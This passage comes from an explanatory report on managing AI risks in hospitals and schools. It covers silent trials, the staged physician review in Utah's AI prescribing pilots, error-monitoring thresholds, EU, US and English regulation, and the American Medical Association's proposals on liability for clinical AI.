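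The second step already exposes a weakness. If the draft is the doctor's only feedback, any information missing from the model's input will be missing for the doctor too. The analysts can notice this without knowing that the connection is faulty. They can also record who can correct each problem, which Rismani and colleagues consider one of the method's main benefits.

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems, including a Dutch model designed to warn of sepsis in premature babies, and found that it needed only a few changes for AI. Four people tested an early version of their guide. These trials show that the method is usable, but not that it prevents accidents or finds more hazards than simpler methods. Its success depends on who takes part. For example, a ward pharmacist might know that restarted drugs appear in a different part of the record, which an outside analyst might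 not think to ask about.

### What incident records contain and lack

One hospital may see a fault only once, but a shared reporting system could show that the same fault has occurred at several hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve medical devices. Manufacturers must report all three, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The reports usually identify the product and describe what happened, and some include the manufacturer's findings.

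These reports can suggest a problem but rarely contain enough detail to trace it. A typical report omits the model's input text, instructions and draft, so another investigator can't replay the case. Investigators also can't calculate a failure rate from the reports, because they don't record how often people used the device without trouble. Software that only drafts documents often falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the apixaban case might never appear in these reports.

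ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Such a network could be very useful for faults in record connections. If three hospitals with the same supplier each reported one missing drug, someone comparing the reports might notice that staff had paused and restarted all three drugs. But people can report an AI error only if they know that AI was involved. The family doctor who finds that apixaban is missing may not know that a model drafted the summary unless the hospital labels it.

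Schools appear to have no comparable network. The public AI Incident Database accepts reports from any sector, but a news story seldom includes the input and settings needed to replay a failure. Local investigations can reveal more about where a failure occurred. In Baltimore County, outsiders could see from the official timeline of the false gun alert that the failure came after the human review.

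A school could fairly cheaply keep the records it needs to investigate disputed marks. For each piece of work, it would save the essay, the marking instructions, the software version, the suggested mark and any change the teacher made. If a pupil complained, the school could run the same essay again, first unchanged and then with the pupil's name removed or the previous instructions restored, to see whether the mark changed. It would need to protect these records and decide when to delete them, since they would contain children's work and personal details.

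## At which stage can each risk be controlled, and by whom?

The organisation that caused a failure may not be the one best placed to prevent another. In the apixaban case, the supplier could repair the record connection, but the hospital could also protect patients by showing doctors the medicines each patient was taking when admitted. Fewer organisations can control some other risks. For example, a hospital can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights, and giving ward staff more time to check drafts is outside a developer's control.

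| Control | What it can stop | What it misses | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Broad areas of dangerous knowledge, and some text that encourages bad behaviour | False facts that look like true ones, and anything a user or search tool supplies later | Developer |
| Post-training | Compliance with harmful requests, and bad behaviour in situations like those in the training | Situations the training did not cover, and later training that undoes it | Developer, or a supplier that fine-tunes the model |
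| Product design | Outdated doses, full answers during maths practice, cancelled alerts that still look live | Uses the designers did not expect, and errors in the lists and records the product relies on | Supplier, and the deployer for its own settings |
| Local testing | Wrong thresholds, missing data, poor results for local patients or pupils | Rare failures, and how people respond to the output | Hospital or school, with the supplier's help |
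| Staged introduction | Common failures in real use, before they affect many people | Rare or slow harms, and carelessness that sets in later | Deployer, supplier or regulator |
| Monitoring | Continuing harm after an update or a change in patients | Harm that nobody records, and harm to the first people affected | Deployer for outcomes, developer for patterns across customers |
| Withdrawal | Further harm from a system known to be faulty | Harm already done, and copies of published weights | Whoever runs the system, or a regulator |

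Prediction tools also depend on an earlier choice of what to predict. The maker of the US care-management tool could correct its proxy label for every customer at once. A hospital could have found the problem by comparing the tool's scores with patients' illnesses, but without access to the training process, it could only have adjusted for the problem or stopped using the tool.

Early controls protect every customer, and later ones deal with conditions that the developer can't see. A hospital or school has little control over the stages before product design, so it gets most of its protection from testing, careful introduction and monitoring.

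### Testing on local cases before anyone acts on the output

A hospital can first test a model on its own past cases. This is quick and puts no patient at risk, but the archive can include information that wasn't available at the time. For example, when the model "predicts" what happened at ten, the file may already contain a test result that arrived at noon. Past outcomes also reflect the treatment patients received.

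The next step is a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the system runs on live records but staff don't see its output. El Arab and colleagues place these trials between development and full use, along with checks of how the system fits into daily work.

A silent trial would probably have exposed the fault in the apixaban case. The hospital would have generated hidden drafts from the live connection and compared their medicine lists with those in the doctors' summaries. After a few patients whose drugs had been paused and restarted, someone should have noticed the pattern. A test on prepared case files could have missed the fault, because whoever prepared the files would have included the restart order.

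Silent trials also help a hospital choose an alert threshold. The University of Michigan and Emory Healthcare needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, and each could have found its own by counting hidden alerts for a few months. Nobody acts on a hidden alert, so the outcomes are free of the feedback that distorts later data. But the hospital has to decide in advance what to do if a hidden alert correctly flags a patient whom staff have missed. The patient could die if nobody tells the staff, but telling them spoils the comparison. One compromise is for a clinician outside the ward team to see the most urgent alerts and step in if necessary, and for the analysts to record each time this happens.

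A school can test marking software in much the same way. It could run the software on last year's essays, then on this term's while teachers mark as usual, and compare the marks before any pupil receives one from the software. A silent trial can't test a tutoring chatbot, though, because the harm in the Turkish experiment came from how pupils used it. The school would have to let some classes use the chatbot and then give every class an exam without it.

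A silent trial would have counted the detector's false alarms, but the failure in Baltimore County came after people had correctly rejected a false gun alert. A drill in which safety staff cancelled an alert and someone checked what the principal saw would have had a better chance of exposing the problem.

### Utah's acne pilot: loosening supervision in stages

Once people start acting on a system's output, the deployer can limit the damage by starting small. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne, with "three stages of physician review" (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health, the company in the pilot, says that no other US state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions.

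Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The system then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers mild to moderate acne and that the company's clinicians handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

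1. **The first 100 patients.** Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. **Up to 500 patients.** The system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. **Later patients.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a clinician.

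To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

#### What can 100 patients reveal?

Suppose the first 100 prescriptions include no failures. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each prescription has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

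*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

So the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. For other numbers of patients, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of patients.

| Patients with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
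| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

These limits apply to the average patient. If only ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, and the system makes no mistakes with them, its failure rate for people with dark skin could still be as high as 26%. To rule out a serious problem, the pilot would need to recruit enough of these patients or test the system on more photographs of dark skin.

The agreement target has a similar weakness. A system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. But a system whose true rate is exactly 95% still has about a 38% chance of failing. Automation bias may also inflate agreement if physicians see the system's choice before making their own. A stricter test would ask one physician to decide from the questionnaire and photographs alone.

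Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases. That many cases could expose much rarer failures if they resemble the app's real patients. They would reveal less about what happens when someone takes a photograph in bad light or doesn't mention a pregnancy.

In the third stage, a 10% sample could easily miss an occasional bad prescription. If there were ten in a month, the sample would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them. Reviewing every side effect helps, but a patient whose rash isn't acne may have no side effect to report. The app's weekly check-ins can help such patients, because those who don't improve get passed to a clinician.

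Acne is a sensible place to start because a 3% failure rate might be tolerable if most failures mean a patient gets a cream that does little good, but the same rate would be alarming for blood thinners.

#### An earlier pilot with riskier drugs

Another company in Utah, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The first phase averages 1.3 patients per drug, which is far too few to test any one drug, so the result depends on assuming that the system handles similar drugs in similar ways.

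Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would question about 65 of them. Some physicians may have been overly cautious, so the figure of 65 isn't an estimate of harm. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

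In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the pilot should reach the third, when physicians would check only random samples. The state says it will require consistent safety in each phase before starting the next, and can change or cancel the pilot if the system doesn't meet safety benchmarks.

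### Monitoring, and deciding when to stop

A hospital that monitors a system needs to decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the system. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on the tool may explain away each month of poor results. El Arab and colleagues found little agreement on how a hospital should respond once performance has fallen too far.

Suppose a hospital checks 100 signed discharge summaries a month and normally finds about two with a significant error. It pauses the drafting tool and investigates if it finds six or more. If the error rate stayed at 2%, chance would still trigger a pause in about 1.6% of months, or roughly once every five years. If an update raised the rate to 6%, the hospital would have a 56% chance of catching the problem in the first month and an 81% chance of catching it within two. Checking 200 summaries a month would find the problem sooner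 but take twice the work.

The person who runs the check needs the authority to switch the system off, and the hospital needs something to replace it. The easiest replacement is the previous version, if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise, doctors have to write the summaries themselves, which takes longer and only works if they can still write them well. A school that stops using marking software halfway through a term also has to decide whether to re-mark the work it has already returned.

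Withdrawal works best for a hosted model, because a hospital can disconnect it within minutes and the developer can withdraw it everywhere. Neither can recall published weights, so the last reliable chance to control dangerous knowledge in an open model is before release.

### What does the law require of each organisation?

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides duties by role. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 53 requires these providers to publish a summary of their training content and to give technical information to companies that build on their models. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

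These rules apply to the earliest stages, but a summary of training content won't show a hospital whether a model learned an outdated dose. The information for companies that build on a model is more useful, because a supplier can ask about the model's known limits before building a product.

A second set of duties applies to "high-risk" uses. In education, these include AI that decides admissions, evaluates what pupils have learned, or watches for cheating during tests. In health, they include systems that triage emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Several of the duties match hazards that appear in hospitals and schools:

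- **Article 10** requires the provider to use training and test data that suit the people and place the system is for.
- **Article 14** requires a design that helps the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias.
- **Article 15** requires systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback from their own biased outputs.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

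A deployer can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act if it changes the purpose of a general system so that the use becomes high-risk. A hospital that wrote its own instructions for an ordinary chatbot and used it to triage emergency patients could therefore take on those duties without expecting to.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set its high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most of the listed uses, such as marking and triage, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A hospital or school should check the amended text before relying on a supplier's high-risk duties.

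#### The United States

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and most of its requirements fall on the manufacturer. *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026*, from the Minnesota Medical Association, points out that much AI with clinical uses falls outside this definition, and that no national policy governs how organisations develop and adopt it.

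Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to clinicians can be exempt from device regulation if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and if clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation itself. The law thus treats a clinician's review as a safeguard. That is reasonable when the clinician has the time and information to review properly, but a rushed doctor may accept a recommendation without checking its basis, even when it is easy to find.

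When software does count as a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, then retrain the product within that plan without a new application. The plan sets out how the manufacturer will test each change, but a hospital would still want to test the product on its own cases after an update.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that aren't based on a product's actual risk. Hospitals generally want developers and suppliers to do the monitoring, because they find it hard to spot flaws in systems whose workings they can't see. Neither side can do all the monitoring alone, because developers rarely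 learn patients' outcomes and hospitals rarely have enough cases to find a rare fault.

#### England's schools

England's Department for Education has published *Generative AI: product safety standards*, which applies mainly to companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. It covers filtering of harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. A January 2026 revision added standards on manipulation and on pupils' mental health and cognitive, emotional and social development.

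Under the standards, the developer of the underlying model may have to meet some of the requirements, but the company dealing with the school is responsible for making sure that it has. This suits schools, which lack the access and staff to question a developer about how it trained the model. It also means that a supplier can't excuse a harmful answer by saying that another company made the model.

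Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who could get full answers from AI did worse in a later exam, and the section on cognitive development addresses this harm. A supplier can discourage pupils from seeking full answers in its own product, but not in the free chatbots on their phones. Schools remain responsible for safeguarding and data protection, and for deciding when pupils should work without AI.

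### Who should be liable when a patient is harmed?

Regulation sets duties in advance, and liability law decides who pays if harm occurs. Courts have little precedent for AI. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could avoid liability by contract even when a doctor had little chance of noticing the software's mistake.

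For Utah's acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system. The company's terms for users can't exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Under the agreement, the state's permission isn't an endorsement, and patients who suffer physical harm keep most other legal remedies.

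#### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants lawmakers to make broader changes to who bears the cost. It set out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and health organisations in an issue brief, and in November 2026 it adopted a policy calling for new state and federal laws. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the brief's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

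Bettelheim reports the main demands of the November policy:

| Group | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended |
| AI companies | Adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of their products' limits and performance |
| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology suppliers | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product |

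The framework also targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). These clauses may require a hospital to cover a supplier's losses from a claim, even if the supplier was better placed to prevent the harm.

The best argument for the proposal is that it would put the cost on organisations that can change the system. The AMA cites a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which a physician may have no way to verify. The apixaban case is similar, because doctors noticed the missing drug far more often when the screen also showed the admission list. A hospital or supplier that had to pay would have a reason to improve the screen, but making individual doctors pay would do little to change it.

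But a shield could also make doctors less careful. Their review still matters, and a doctor who isn't liable for an error has one less reason to read a draft closely, though most would still want to protect their patients. Much would also depend on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell doctors to check every draft, a supplier could argue that a doctor who missed an error hadn't used the product as intended. Doctors could then lose the protection in the cases for which the AMA wants it.

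Some physicians take a stricter view of their own role. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a panellist says that physicians who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The panellist also wants developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do, so the two positions agree on disclosure and differ mainly on who is responsible when disclosure isn't enough.

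A narrower rule might keep most of the benefits of both. A court could ask whether an ordinary doctor, with the time and information the hospital provided, should have noticed the error. The doctor would be liable for signing a draft that named the wrong patient, but probably not for missing a restart order that never appeared on the screen. The court would need evidence of what reviewers usually catch, which a hospital could collect by testing them with planted errors.

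The proposal also says little about doctors who reject good advice, as officers in the Kenyan trial often did. If a law protected doctors who followed an AI product but not those who overruled it, some might follow advice they believed was wrong.

### Do the rules concentrate on the wrong stages?

Governance documents mention risks most often at the later stages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative wants them to give more attention to data collection, so that risks are managed while a system is being built rather than in response to its faults.

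In these documents, five kinds of risk, including security weaknesses, loss of privacy and unreliable performance, appear at all six stages the Initiative used. Risks to society and risks specific to the most advanced models appear at fewer stages, and they include some of the risks for which early action matters most.

The emphasis on later stages seems sensible for most hazards in hospitals and schools. Nobody could have set the right sepsis threshold for Emory while collecting training data, and no filter would have kept a cancelled gun alert from reaching a principal. Later rules can also influence earlier decisions. For example, a supplier that has to pay for harmful errors has a reason to ask the developer harder questions, and the developer has a reason to answer them if it wants to keep its customers. Counting where documents mention risk doesn't capture this effect.

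The gap looks real in two places. The first is dangerous knowledge in models with published weights, because later controls can't recall a copy and an attacker has no reason to use a hospital's safeguards. The second is information about the model. A hospital can test for an outdated dose without knowing which web page it came from, but it can't easily choose its tests if the supplier won't disclose what the model learned from, what outcome it predicts, or when it last changed. Only the developer and supplier have these facts, so a duty to disclose them has to begin before the hospital installs anything.
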